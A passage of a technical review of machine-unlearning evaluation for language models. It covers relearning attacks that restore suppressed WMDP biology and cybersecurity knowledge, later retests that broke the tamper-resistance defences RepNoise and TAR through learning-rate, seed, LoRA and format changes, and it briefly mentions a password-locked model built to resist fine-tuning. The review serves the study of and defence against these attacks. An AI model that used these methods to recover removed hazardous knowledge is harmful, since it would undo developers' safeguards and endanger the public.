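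Open questions are less exposed to this problem than multiple-choice ones. Hu and colleagues used some of the same fictitious authors, but their control model had to produce exact titles and never succeeded. The control result of 31.2 percent is similarly reassuring for Random Birthdays. That reassurance does not extend to Deeb and Roger's three other data sets, because there is no model that lacks those facts but is otherwise equal to Llama 3.

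For those data sets, one can at least estimate how much a guessing habit might contribute. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46 percent accuracy on the full set of WMDP biology questions. If the original model scored 70 percent, an unlearned model that knew nothing and had acquired this habit from T would have a recovery rate of 66 percent, a large part of the reported 88 percent. In Years, every option is a year, so length doesn't help, but a model could do better than chance by choosing a middle value if the wrong years tend to lie on both sides of the right one.

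Results also depend on how the model's choice is scored. Evaluators usually take the option letter the model gives the highest probability. Feng and colleagues compared this with scoring by the probability of the answer's text, using models that had unlearned WMDP biology. After fine-tuning, these models tended to match the original model's accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, especially if they had been unlearned with NPO. Recovery under both scoring methods is much better evidence that the model knows the fact than recovery under only one.

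Independence is also difficult to achieve with real events. One fact in Years is that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. This happened two days after the dictator Francisco Franco died, so a model that has kept the date of Franco's death could infer the answer. By the mutual-information definition, the fact would still be in the weights, because the year can be determined from them. But the unlearning method might have erased the fact about Juan Carlos, rather than hidden it, and left the one about Franco, which it was not meant to remove. Such inferences are unlikely to restore almost all of the original accuracy across hundreds of unrelated events, but they mean that a fact can be present in the weights without being stored and suppressed.

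The attack may also repair a generally damaged model, as it probably did after the 100 unlearning requests in Xu and colleagues' experiments. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a relearning attack on a model ruined by gradient ascent raised accuracy on the forget set by 16.5 points, but also raised accuracy on general questions from 26.3 to 54.5 percent. The study attributes the forget-set gain to a partial repair of the model rather than to the return of specific knowledge. Even a repaired model cannot guess a random birthday, so correct answers to such questions would have to come from the weights. Evaluators can check whether repair is a possible explanation by measuring general accuracy before and after the attack.

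### When the left-out facts do not return

The test can miss a few surviving facts even when accuracy on V stays near chance, accuracy on T rises, and the original model still does well on V after the same retraining. With Deeb and Roger's 5.5-point margin of error, a model that scores at chance on V could still know about 7 percent of the facts in V.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) show in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that knowledge can survive such a result. They first reproduced the usual recovery in a simple classifier. After it had unlearned two groups of points together, relearning one group raised accuracy on the other from 2 to 93 percent. They then unlearned in stages. With three groups of facts, A, B and C, the model unlearns A while keeping B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. The aim is to suppress each group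 through a different mechanism, so that undoing one leaves another in place.

Qian and colleagues applied this to a language model with 7 billion weights, using RMU at each stage and random thirds of WMDP as the groups. Retraining on multiple-choice questions about C left accuracy on A at 26 percent, close to guessing, compared with 43 percent after ordinary RMU. Retraining on A, however, brought C back to 50 percent, so the outcome depended on which facts the attacker had. When the researchers retrained on plain text about C instead of questions, accuracy on A rose to 36 percent. The text may have contained some information about A, which could be checked by training a model that had never learned A on the same text. If it did not, the model still had knowledge of A that retraining on questions had failed to restore.

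This is a milder version of the separate hiding that Deeb and Roger had expected to defeat their test. An evaluator can reduce the risk by drawing T at random from the whole forget set, so that T probably includes facts from every stage of the unlearning and retraining on it may undo all the mechanisms. Splitting by subject, as Deeb and Roger do for MMLU, gives less protection. No split would help against a developer who trained a model to reveal the facts only when given a secret password and also made it resistant to fine-tuning.

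The low recovery of random birthdays after gradient difference is better evidence of removal than most failed attacks provide, because the same retraining has worked on facts of this kind. It recovered birthdays that RMU had suppressed, and it recovered birthdays after gradient difference when Deeb and Roger had confined the unlearning to layers that did not store them. The most likely explanation is that when gradient difference could change every layer, it destroyed most of what fine-tuning had added. The experiment directly shows only that retraining on 628 birthdays, at six learning rates and in one question format, did not bring back most of the others.

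## Fine-tuning on loosely related and unrelated data

Fine-tuning on harmless text can restore forgotten knowledge, which Hu and colleagues call benign relearning. This means that a company fine-tuning a model to answer insurance questions could restore the knowledge unintentionally, even though it usually has none of the forgotten data. Researchers have tried public articles about the forgotten subject, texts on neighbouring subjects and meaningless filler, with very different results, and they disagree about what makes such data work. If recovery depends on the subject, a fine-tuning service could protect itself by screening customers' data for that subject, but if it depends on the form of the text, as Yoon and colleagues argue, this screening would miss the most effective data.

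### Public text about the forgotten subject

Hu and colleagues used public information to fine-tune two models that had unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, Zephyr-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same topics and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them. They made sure that no paragraph directly answered a test question. They then asked the fine-tuned models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10.

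Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning. The table gives its average scores after unlearning with LoRA, and again after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

Relearning reversed 83 to 85 percent of the drop with each method. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA makes unlearning easier to undo because it changes few parameters. Their averages don't clearly support this, since relearning also raised the score from 1.27 to 6.2 after unlearning by gradient ascent on all of a model's weights.

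These scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. The judge rates the whole reply, so a model that writes gibberish scores near 1 regardless of what knowledge it retains, and NPO had lowered the score to the minimum. Fine-tuning on any well-written English might restore fluent writing and earn a few points for replies that stay on topic without containing the answer. To measure how much fluency adds to the score, an evaluator could fine-tune a model trained on data filtered to exclude this knowledge on the same paragraphs and have the same judge rate its replies.

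Memorised passages give clearer evidence. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorised the text, and then made it unlearn the excerpt. The relearning set was a collection of general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by a GPT model, with no text from the excerpt. They took 15 passages of 80 words, gave the model the first half of each and asked it to continue. They scored the continuations with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The scores fell after unlearning and rose again after relearning, especially in the models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO. Some continuations reproduced the book word for word. Facts about the characters could not have supplied those sentences, so the model must have had them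 in its weights.

### A few examples from a neighbouring subject

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, varied both the source and the amount of the relearning data. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B with LoRA on 5 to 1,000 examples from one of three sources:

- the forget set, made up of abstracts of papers on hazardous biology
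- a retain set of papers on general biology
- WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with almost no hazardous content.

They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO. They used DPO as an example of ordinary safety training, teaching the model to refuse questions about hazardous biology. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

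| Relearning set | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered completely. Fine-tuning on ten retain examples lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general exam, by less than 2 points, so a user would hardly notice a difference in the model's other abilities. Results on the cybersecurity questions were similar, but the gains were smaller because the original model scored only 42.6 percent on them. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set raised the RMU model from 27.7 to 41.7 percent and the other two models to 40.0 percent.

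The ten retain examples that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated are about general biology, which is close to the forgotten subject. But they contain too little text for ordinary learning to explain the recovery. The RMU model gained 31.7 points, or about 400 of the 1,273 questions, after training on ten texts of at most 1,024 tokens each. Those texts cannot have contained 400 answers, particularly as the retain set leaves out the hazardous material. The model also trained on plain text, so it had no practice with multiple-choice questions that might have improved its guessing.

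The results for NPO and DPO are less certain. Łucki and colleagues trained these models on multiple-choice questions made from the biology texts and used the same kind of questions for relearning. After five forgotten examples, the NPO model scored 47.4 percent, barely above the 46 percent that O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest option. A few examples may have just restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The complete recovery after 1,000 examples is much harder to explain this way.

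Larger relearning sets also meant longer training. Łucki and colleagues went through the data three times and updated the weights after every example, so ten examples gave 30 updates and 1,000 gave 3,000. The improvement with more data therefore combines the effects of more varied text and more updates. Repeating ten examples for 3,000 updates would separate the two effects, although the model might overfit.

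RMU may be so easy to reverse because it hides knowledge behind an added signal. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, suggest that the random vector used in RMU floods the model's activations and blocks access to the knowledge. Replacing it with a vector associated with truthful answers made little difference. Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4 to 28.2 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the random vector. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7 percent without any fine-tuning. They found the direction in which its activations differed from the original model's at each layer and removed that direction while the model ran. If unlearning consists mainly of such a signal, fine-tuning needs only to weaken it, and the subject of the fine-tuning text may not matter much.

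### Female names, Japanese text and gibberish

In the "Anthony Mark" experiment, a model unlearned lists of male names. The experiment gives a cleaner measure of how relearning depends on the fine-tuning data's relation to the unlearned text, because Hu and colleagues controlled what the model had learned. They also fine-tuned this model on other texts, none of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark", and counted how often it produced the pair.

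| Relearning text | Outputs with the pair |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No relearning | 0% |

Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that relatedness matters, and the increase from 20 to 100 percent is large. But the Japanese text did no better than gibberish, even though it contains the word most closely tied to the answer. The female names, which contain neither half of the pair but resemble the forgotten lists in language and form, did somewhat better. If the percentages come from the same 100 prompts as the main experiment, the difference between 20 and 9 percent is only slightly larger than chance would often produce. Still, these results hint that a relearning text may need the right form as well as the right subject.

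### The dispute over BLUR's three tiers

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to study how the relevance of the relearning text affects recovery. For each forgotten subject, it has three relearning sets, of high, middle and low relevance, none of which contains the information needed to answer the test questions. The low-relevance set is always 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin used as placeholder text.

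| Forgotten subject | High relevance | Middle relevance |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | General background from the public-text experiment | College biology |
| Harry Potter | Passages about Harry | Wizards and magic |
| 200 famous people (the RWKU benchmark) | Films and celebrities | Car brands |

Yoon and colleagues describe BLUR's results as following this order, with the most relevant text restoring the most knowledge. They argue that the comparison was unfair because BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each relearning set, which gave the model more updates on the larger sets. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking of the tiers depended on when it was measured. On WMDP, for example, the high and middle tiers had the same number of updates in one pass, but the middle tier overtook the high tier after two updates.

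They repeated the experiment with gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of each that also keeps the model's other predictions stable. For each dataset, every tier now got the same number of updates (9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for the famous people). They tested the model after each update and kept the best score. The advantage of relevant text largely disappeared. In many cases the middle tier did almost as well as the high tier, and on Harry Potter even Lorem ipsum did about as well as the other two.

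This is good evidence that unequal training had exaggerated the effect of relevance. It is weaker evidence that Lorem ipsum restores knowledge of Harry Potter, because both BLUR and the repeat measure recovery with ROUGE-L, which scores a model's answer by the words it shares, in the same order, with the original model's answer. If the original model answers "Harry's birthday is July 31" and the relearned one answers "Harry's birthday is March 5", three of the five words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.6. A model that gradient ascent has reduced to gibberish could score much higher just by writing sentences again. Counting correct names and dates would show whether the tiers restore the same amount of knowledge.

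### Same form or same authors

To separate form from subject, Yoon and colleagues turned to TOFU's invented authors. They took a version of Llama 2 that had learned all 200 authors and made it forget ten of them. The target questions give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. There were two relearning sets:

- The same-author set asks other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where an author was born or which prizes she has won.
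- The same-form set asks for full names, as the target questions do, but only those of authors the model was supposed to remember.

They measured how alike two sentences are with the Levenshtein distance $d$, the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sentence gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

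$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

For example, changing "born in Lima" to "born in Rome" replaces three of 12 characters, so the similarity is 0.75. The average similarity to the target set was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-author set. The same-form set was also much closer on two other measures, one based on the grammatical roles of the words and the other on the structure of the sentences.

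The next table gives the share of forgotten names that the model produced exactly, after different numbers of relearning updates.

| Updates | Same authors, other questions | Same form, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The same-form set restored more names than the other set after all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). SCRUB had suppressed the names soonest, yet the same-form set could restore them completely. As a control, the researchers gave the same fine-tuning to a model trained only on the 190 retained authors. It never produced a forgotten name with either set, so the answers must have come from information the unlearned models still contained. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests a test of about ten names, but a difference between 0 and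 70 percent is still convincing.

However, the two relearning sets differ in task as well as form. In the same-form set, the model has to produce a name from a birthplace and date, as in the test. In the same-author set, the questions already contain the name, so the model sees the forgotten names throughout fine-tuning but can copy them into its answers and gets little practice in recalling them. The experiment shows that sharing an author isn't enough, but not whether the recovery comes from the wording or the task. Fine-tuning on questions that ask for other authors' names in completely different words would help to separate the two.

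Yoon and colleagues ran two further experiments on knowledge from a model's main training. In one, Llama 2 unlearned ten trivia questions about Harry Potter. Fine-tuning it on passages about Harry had little effect, although the passages answered five of the ten questions at least in part. Fine-tuning it on questions of the same form about other stories, such as when Frodo Baggins was born, had a strong effect. Some scores exceeded the original model's, which suggests that part of the gain came from learning to answer trivia questions well. GPT-4o graded how well each reply answered the question, so a better style of answering could raise the score.

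The other experiment used a passage from a scientific review of two enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. Yoon and colleagues replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that the enzymes appeared on the surface of kayaks instead of cells, and fine-tuned an unlearned Zephyr-7B on the result. After about 24 updates, the model's answers about the real enzymes were almost as good as before unlearning. Fine-tuning on nonsense questions in the same format as the test questions worked less well. This suggests that the relearning text should resemble the text the model unlearned, even if the test has a different format. But the altered passage still named one of the enzymes and mentioned a catalytic ion, so it kept some of its original subject. The test also had only five questions.

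Yoon and colleagues also use similarity in form to explain the BLUR results. The three Harry Potter tiers have similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 to the target set, which fits their nearly equal recovery. But the same-author set in TOFU had a higher similarity, 0.23, and restored nothing. The similarity score is therefore useful for comparing relearning sets within one experiment, but it does not predict how much knowledge a text will restore.

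### What the gradients and sentence openings reveal

Yoon and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients of the unlearned model. If $g_R$ is the gradient of the loss on the relearning set and $g_T$ that of the loss on the target set, a small step of fine-tuning on the relearning set changes the target loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_T\approx-\eta\,g_R\cdot g_T=-\eta\,\lVert g_R\rVert\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos\theta$$

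where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. This is the same geometry as in the network with two weights. If the gradients are equally long and the cosine is 0.5, a step on the relearning set lowers the target loss half as much as a step on the target set itself. With all three unlearning methods, the same-form set had a considerably higher cosine than the same-author set. The model's activations at the end of each text were more alike too.

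The target loss can fall without the model recovering the names, because most of the words in an answer such as "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" belong to a template that recurs in many answers. Yoon and colleagues therefore computed the loss separately for template words and names. As unlearning went on, the loss grew faster on the template than on the names, so the model had mainly become worse at starting the sentence.

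They confirmed this by writing the start of the answer for the model, up to the word before the name. The unlearned model then supplied the correct name about 90 percent of the time without any fine-tuning, however long the unlearning had lasted. Fine-tuning on the same-form set probably works by teaching the model to write that opening again. This also explains why earlier experiments with prompts, such as those of Xu and colleagues, can fail while fine-tuning succeeds, because few prompts contain the missing opening.

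### Paraphrasing the forget set

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose varying the questions before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each target question in several ways, discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or differed too little, and left the answers unchanged. A question about a geologist born in Karachi might become a chatty remark about a writer's birthday that ends by asking for the name. The average similarity between the forget set and the same-form relearning set dropped from 0.45 to 0.22.

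After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the new questions, fine-tuning on the same-form set recovered none of the names. Giving the model the start of the answer recovered 30 percent of them after 25 steps of unlearning, but none after more steps. Paraphrases from the much smaller Llama 3 8B worked almost as well as those from GPT-4o, so the method does not require an expensive model.

The model also reached the point of forgetting sooner, so it had less time to lose other knowledge. The table gives the average of three performance measures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

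| Knowledge to keep | Original questions | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Retained TOFU authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Both models did badly on the retained authors. The average probability score for the correct answers was 0.06 after unlearning on paraphrased questions and 0.004 after unlearning on the original questions. Paraphrasing helped, but a developer would not want to release either model.

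The relearning test also favoured the new method. Yoon and colleagues report that relearning works best when its text has the same form as the text the model unlearned, but the relearning set kept the original form while the paraphrased forget set had many. A fairer attack would use questions about other authors' names, phrased in the same variety of forms. Starting the answer for the model also failed to recover the names, which is some evidence that they had become harder to reach, but that test used the original template too.

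### Why other experiments find little recovery

Fine-tuning on harmless text does not always fully restore unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues restored the multiple-choice accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, but they could not get it to complete sentences from the forgotten material. Relearning was also more effective when they knew which layer RMU had changed. In the earlier examples, unrelated data had little effect on Xu and colleagues' WAGLE model, and retained data alone had little effect in *Distance Is Not Enough*.

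The unlearning method explains part of the disagreement. RMU adds a signal at one layer, which a few updates can weaken, while gradient ascent changes the predictions of many words throughout a text. Consistent with this, Łucki and colleagues found that ten retain examples reversed about 92 percent of RMU's effect on the biology questions but only 66 percent of NPO's. A method that leaves most weights untouched may also do less general damage that fine-tuning on unrelated data could repair, which could be one reason for the small effect in the WAGLE experiment.

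Training budgets also differ greatly. Yoon and colleagues' repeat of BLUR used at most 30 updates, while Łucki and colleagues used up to 3,000, with a learning rate 20 times as high. The amount of data matters too. Small amounts of unrelated text restored nothing in Xu and colleagues' main experiment, but large amounts restored most of the lost accuracy. A null result with a handful of examples is therefore weak evidence that a customer with a large data set would also fail to restore the knowledge.

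The remaining differences come from the form of the data and the way the answers are scored. A sentence-completion test requires the model to write the missing knowledge, while a multiple-choice test only requires it to rank the right option slightly above the others. Scores from a judge or from ROUGE-L can rise just because a broken model becomes fluent again. Reading some of the answers helps to identify such cases, as does comparing the model with one never trained on the unlearned material. Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment has a control, which makes its result more convincing than that of their trivia experiment, even though the trivia questions are closer to real use.

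### When customers fine-tune for ordinary purposes

The RMU result is the most worrying for a developer that sells fine-tuning, because 30 updates on ten harmless texts undid most of the unlearning. Many customers will train for longer than that. They may not know that the model ever had the unlearned knowledge, and they would not notice its return from the model's general performance. People who use the customer's product could then get answers that the developer believed it had removed.

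Screening uploads for dangerous or private subjects would catch a direct attack that uses the forgotten data, but Yoon and colleagues point out that it would miss harmless data with a similar form. Suppose a developer has removed a set of personal records that all follow one template, and a customer uploads its own staff directory in a similar template. The directory shares no names with the forgotten records, and there is no good reason to reject it. Refusing every upload with a similar form would turn away many legitimate customers.

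Restricting customers to LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, does not prevent relearning either. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored the forgotten names faster than fine-tuning all the weights did. The LoRA runs used a learning rate 50 times as high, which may account for much of the difference.

Before release, the developer can measure how serious the problem is by fine-tuning the unlearned model as a customer would. The training data should include typical material, such as customer-service conversations or summaries, and harmless data that copies the form of the forget set. Each run should last for as many updates as the service allows, and the developer should test the model on the target questions several times during the run. The developer should judge the risk by the worst result, because one customer's model can leak the knowledge even if the average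 model does not.

Li and colleagues suggest repeating the unlearning after each customer fine-tunes a hosted model, but this may undo some of the customer's fine-tuning. Filters that check users' questions avoid this problem, and fine-tuning the model does not change them. Hu and colleagues expect that an attacker would need to combine relearning with a jailbreak to get past such a filter. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without a filter, so the developer of an open model has to rely on the changes that unlearning made to the weights.

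## Setting the strength of the test

A fine-tuning run that fails to restore forgotten knowledge may have been too short, badly tuned or unlucky. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two methods meant to withstand fine-tuning and found that small changes to the set-up made both fail. The developers of the first, RepNoise, had reported that a protected model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR (tamper attack resistance), unlearns hazardous biology and then trains the model against simulated attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) had tested TAR with 28 fine-tuning attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps.

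### Learning rate and schedule

In the earlier two-weight network, each training step on fact $a$ multiplies the remaining error on $a$ by $1-2\eta$. After 100 steps with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001, 82 percent of the error remains. With a rate of 0.01, 13 percent remains, and with 0.1, practically none. With a rate above 1, the error grows with every step. An evaluator who tried only a very low or a very high rate would see little recovery and might conclude that the network had permanently lost the fact.

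The remedy is to try several learning rates and keep the best one for each model, as Deeb and Roger did with six. The range also has to be wide enough, because if the best rate is at either end, a better one may lie outside it. *DETER* checked that the next lower and next higher rates both restored the knowledge more slowly than the chosen one, or not at all.

How the learning rate changes during the run also matters. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model with some of the original settings, its loss jumped in the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these updates damaged the model. They then raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps instead of 30, and lowered it slowly afterwards. The loss fell smoothly, and the attack largely restored the model's biology score every time, with about the same compute.

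The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also weaken a test. The main models in *DETER* were trained with Muon, and attacks that used the more common optimizer AdamW were slower.

### Number of steps and batch size

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues that compared developers' claims with outside tests. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best methods lasted only several hundred steps in other researchers' tests. A step count is hard to interpret without the other settings, since 5,000 steps at a tiny learning rate may barely change the model.

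Evaluators often fix the number of passes through the relearning set instead. The number of updates then depends on the batch size, which is how many examples the model processes before each update:

$$\text{updates}=\frac{\text{examples}\times\text{passes}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Six passes through 640 examples give 960 updates with batches of 4, but only 60 with batches of 64. At the same learning rate, the larger batch could make a weak unlearning method look strong. Unequal update counts had a similar effect in the BLUR benchmark. It is safer to keep the number of updates the same and choose the learning rate separately for each batch size.

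### LoRA or full fine-tuning

Resistance to one kind of fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that LoRA largely broke TAR when the settings were otherwise the same as in a full fine-tuning attack. But only 2 of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main result was an average over all 28. If 26 attacks left a model at 25 percent and two raised it to 60 percent, the average would be 27.5 percent, which looks like almost complete resistance. An attacker would use LoRA, so Qi and colleagues argue that evaluators should emphasise the worst case.

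LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Using the same rate for both would often make the LoRA attack too weak, so each needs its own sweep.

### Text format

The format of the questions can hide a model's knowledge even before any fine-tuning. The first released TAR model scored about 25 percent on WMDP's biology questions in the standard format, graded by option letter. The score rose above 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format Llama 3 was trained on and had GPT-4o or people read the full replies. This is strong evidence that the standard test underestimated the model's abilities, but less clear evidence of biological knowledge, since always choosing the longest option would give about the same score.

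TAR's developers removed biology text that had been included in the retain set by mistake, then trained a corrected version. It no longer had this weakness, but it handled harmless biology questions badly.

The format of the relearning text can also affect the result. In Qian and colleagues' layered models, fine-tuning on plain text restored knowledge that fine-tuning on questions did not. Including each fact in both formats is a simple precaution.

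### Random seeds

A random seed determines the order of the training examples. The original RepNoise test used a fixed order, so repeating it gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the highest harmfulness score from the five runs was almost as high as an unprotected Llama 2 model's.

For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks five times each. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

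| Attack | Originally reported | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 32 | about chance | over 60% |
| Batches of 64 | about 45% | over 60% |
| Batches of 64, gradual start over 30 steps | about chance | over 60% |

The original results were within the range of the new runs, so nobody had misreported them. But the best new runs came close to Llama 3's score before unlearning. The first two attacks differ only in batch size, and with five runs each, both succeeded at least once. A reader who saw only the original results might have thought that larger batches made the attack work.

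If an attack succeeds in 30 percent of runs, an evaluator who runs it once will miss it 70 percent of the time, but one who runs it five times will miss it only 17 percent of the time. The evaluator should also check that the order of the training data changes between runs. TAR's code was set to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a software library could replace the random order with a fixed one or override the chosen seed.

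The choice of seed can change which method looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defences, RepNoise and BECON, on three seeds. RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, and BECON had 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. Lower scores are better, so RepNoise did better on the first seed and worse on the other two. RepNoise averaged 32.3 and BECON 25.6.

### When to read the score

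Recovery can fade as the model overfits, which happened with Hu and colleagues' book titles. A weak unlearning method can therefore look strong if the evaluator measures recovery only at the end of fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes on the WMDP questions, averaged accuracy over windows of ten passes and reported the highest average. Averaging makes the result less dependent on a single lucky score.

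Taking the maximum score still favours runs and steps that did well by chance. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the best run and step on one set of forgotten facts and reporting the score on another. The same search is needed for the comparison models.

### Larger sweeps since the first retests

Hossain and colleagues made such searches routine for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of a model and an attack, covering 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. For each pair, they reported the most harmful result among those where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10 percent of its original value.

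Every model, including five with added defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. These experiments removed refusals rather than restoring unlearned facts, so the scores provide little evidence about unlearning. The limit on lost ability is useful for testing both. Without it, the search selected some models that complied with harmful requests but had lost much of their general ability.

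### Knowledge from pretraining and from fine-tuning

The strength of a test also depends on where the model learned the facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The researchers compared real people and landmarks, which the models knew from their main training, with invented ones that they had taught the models by fine-tuning. They then used NPO, with the same settings, to make the models unlearn both kinds.

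Accuracy on the invented people and landmarks fell sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly in both models tested. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others severely damaged the model.

Chew and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the difference. Someone who has just fine-tuned a model on new facts can remove them by going back to the earlier weights, at no cost to other knowledge. For facts from the main training there is no such earlier model. Suppose that unlearning has to lower the score on the target facts by $\gamma$, and that this score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the weights. The weights then have to move at least $\gamma/K$. If a move of length $d$ costs at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$ in other knowledge, the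 loss is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here $\mu$ measures how steeply the damage to the other knowledge grows with distance, and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much a small move could improve that knowledge. The bound holds when $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/(2K)$. With $K=1$, $\mu=2$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, lowering the target score by 0.5 causes damage of at least 0.2, and lowering it by 1 causes damage of at least 0.9.

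The argument assumes that moving the weights in any direction damages other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. A model with billions of weights may well have directions that affect the target facts and little else, and unlearning methods try to find them. The experiments are better evidence for the difference than the argument is, although they all used LoRA and a single seed.

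Chew and colleagues list eight earlier image benchmarks, six of which test only knowledge taught by fine-tuning. They argue that such benchmarks may make unlearning look more effective than it would be on real knowledge. Their experiments measure forgetting, not relearning, but Deeb and Roger's results for random birthdays suggest the same problem.

### Comparing methods at matched checkpoints

A relearning test can favour whichever method unlearned more aggressively. Using the same unlearning settings for every method doesn't solve this, because each method has its own suitable range. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL Min, a form of gradient ascent that keeps the model's predictions on retained data stable. RMU was clearly better at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL Min seemed to have no effect, but KL Min was far better at $5\times10^{-5}$. Each method's settings therefore need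 to be tuned separately before the comparison.

Xiao and colleagues then match the models themselves. They tested whether an existing combination of methods resists relearning better with minor component unlearning (MCU), an addition that aims the unlearning at directions in which the model's activations vary little. They proceeded as follows:

1. Unlearn with each version and save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after every pass. Stop both at the same limit on the loss on Wikipedia text, which measures general damage.
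2. Run the same RTT attack on every checkpoint.
3. Compare checkpoints that had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts before the attack and a similar loss on Wikipedia text.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the matched checkpoints.

| Questions | Version | Before RTT | After RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 |
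| Biology | Without MCU | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 |

In the unmatched comparison on cybersecurity, the model with MCU started at 25.9 percent and the one without it at 20.2 percent, and accuracy rose 11.3 points less with MCU after RTT. After matching, the difference in the rise was 6.6 points, so the unequal starting scores had exaggerated MCU's advantage. Final accuracy was still lower with MCU, by 6.3 points after matching and 5.6 before.

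The matched results come from only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, the fifth of each full set (203 and 144 questions) that was left out of the retraining. A difference of 6.3 points corresponds to fewer than three of 41 questions. Xiao and colleagues score by the probability of the right option, which is steadier than counting correct answers, but repeating the comparison with other random splits would make it more convincing.

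Matching checkpoints on accuracy is also less informative near 25 percent, where further unlearning no longer lowers the score. The cybersecurity checkpoint with MCU had gone through 208 unlearning steps, compared with 96 for the one without it, so some of its resistance could come from the longer unlearning. Also comparing pairs of checkpoints at 35 or 40 percent accuracy would help check this.

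### Telling resistance from a broken model

Knowledge may also fail to return because the model no longer works. The evaluator should measure general performance before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack. Xiao and colleagues measure knowledge with MMLU and fluency with the loss on Wikipedia text. The score after the attack matters because the attack itself can damage the model, as the sudden jump in loss suggests happened with TAR.

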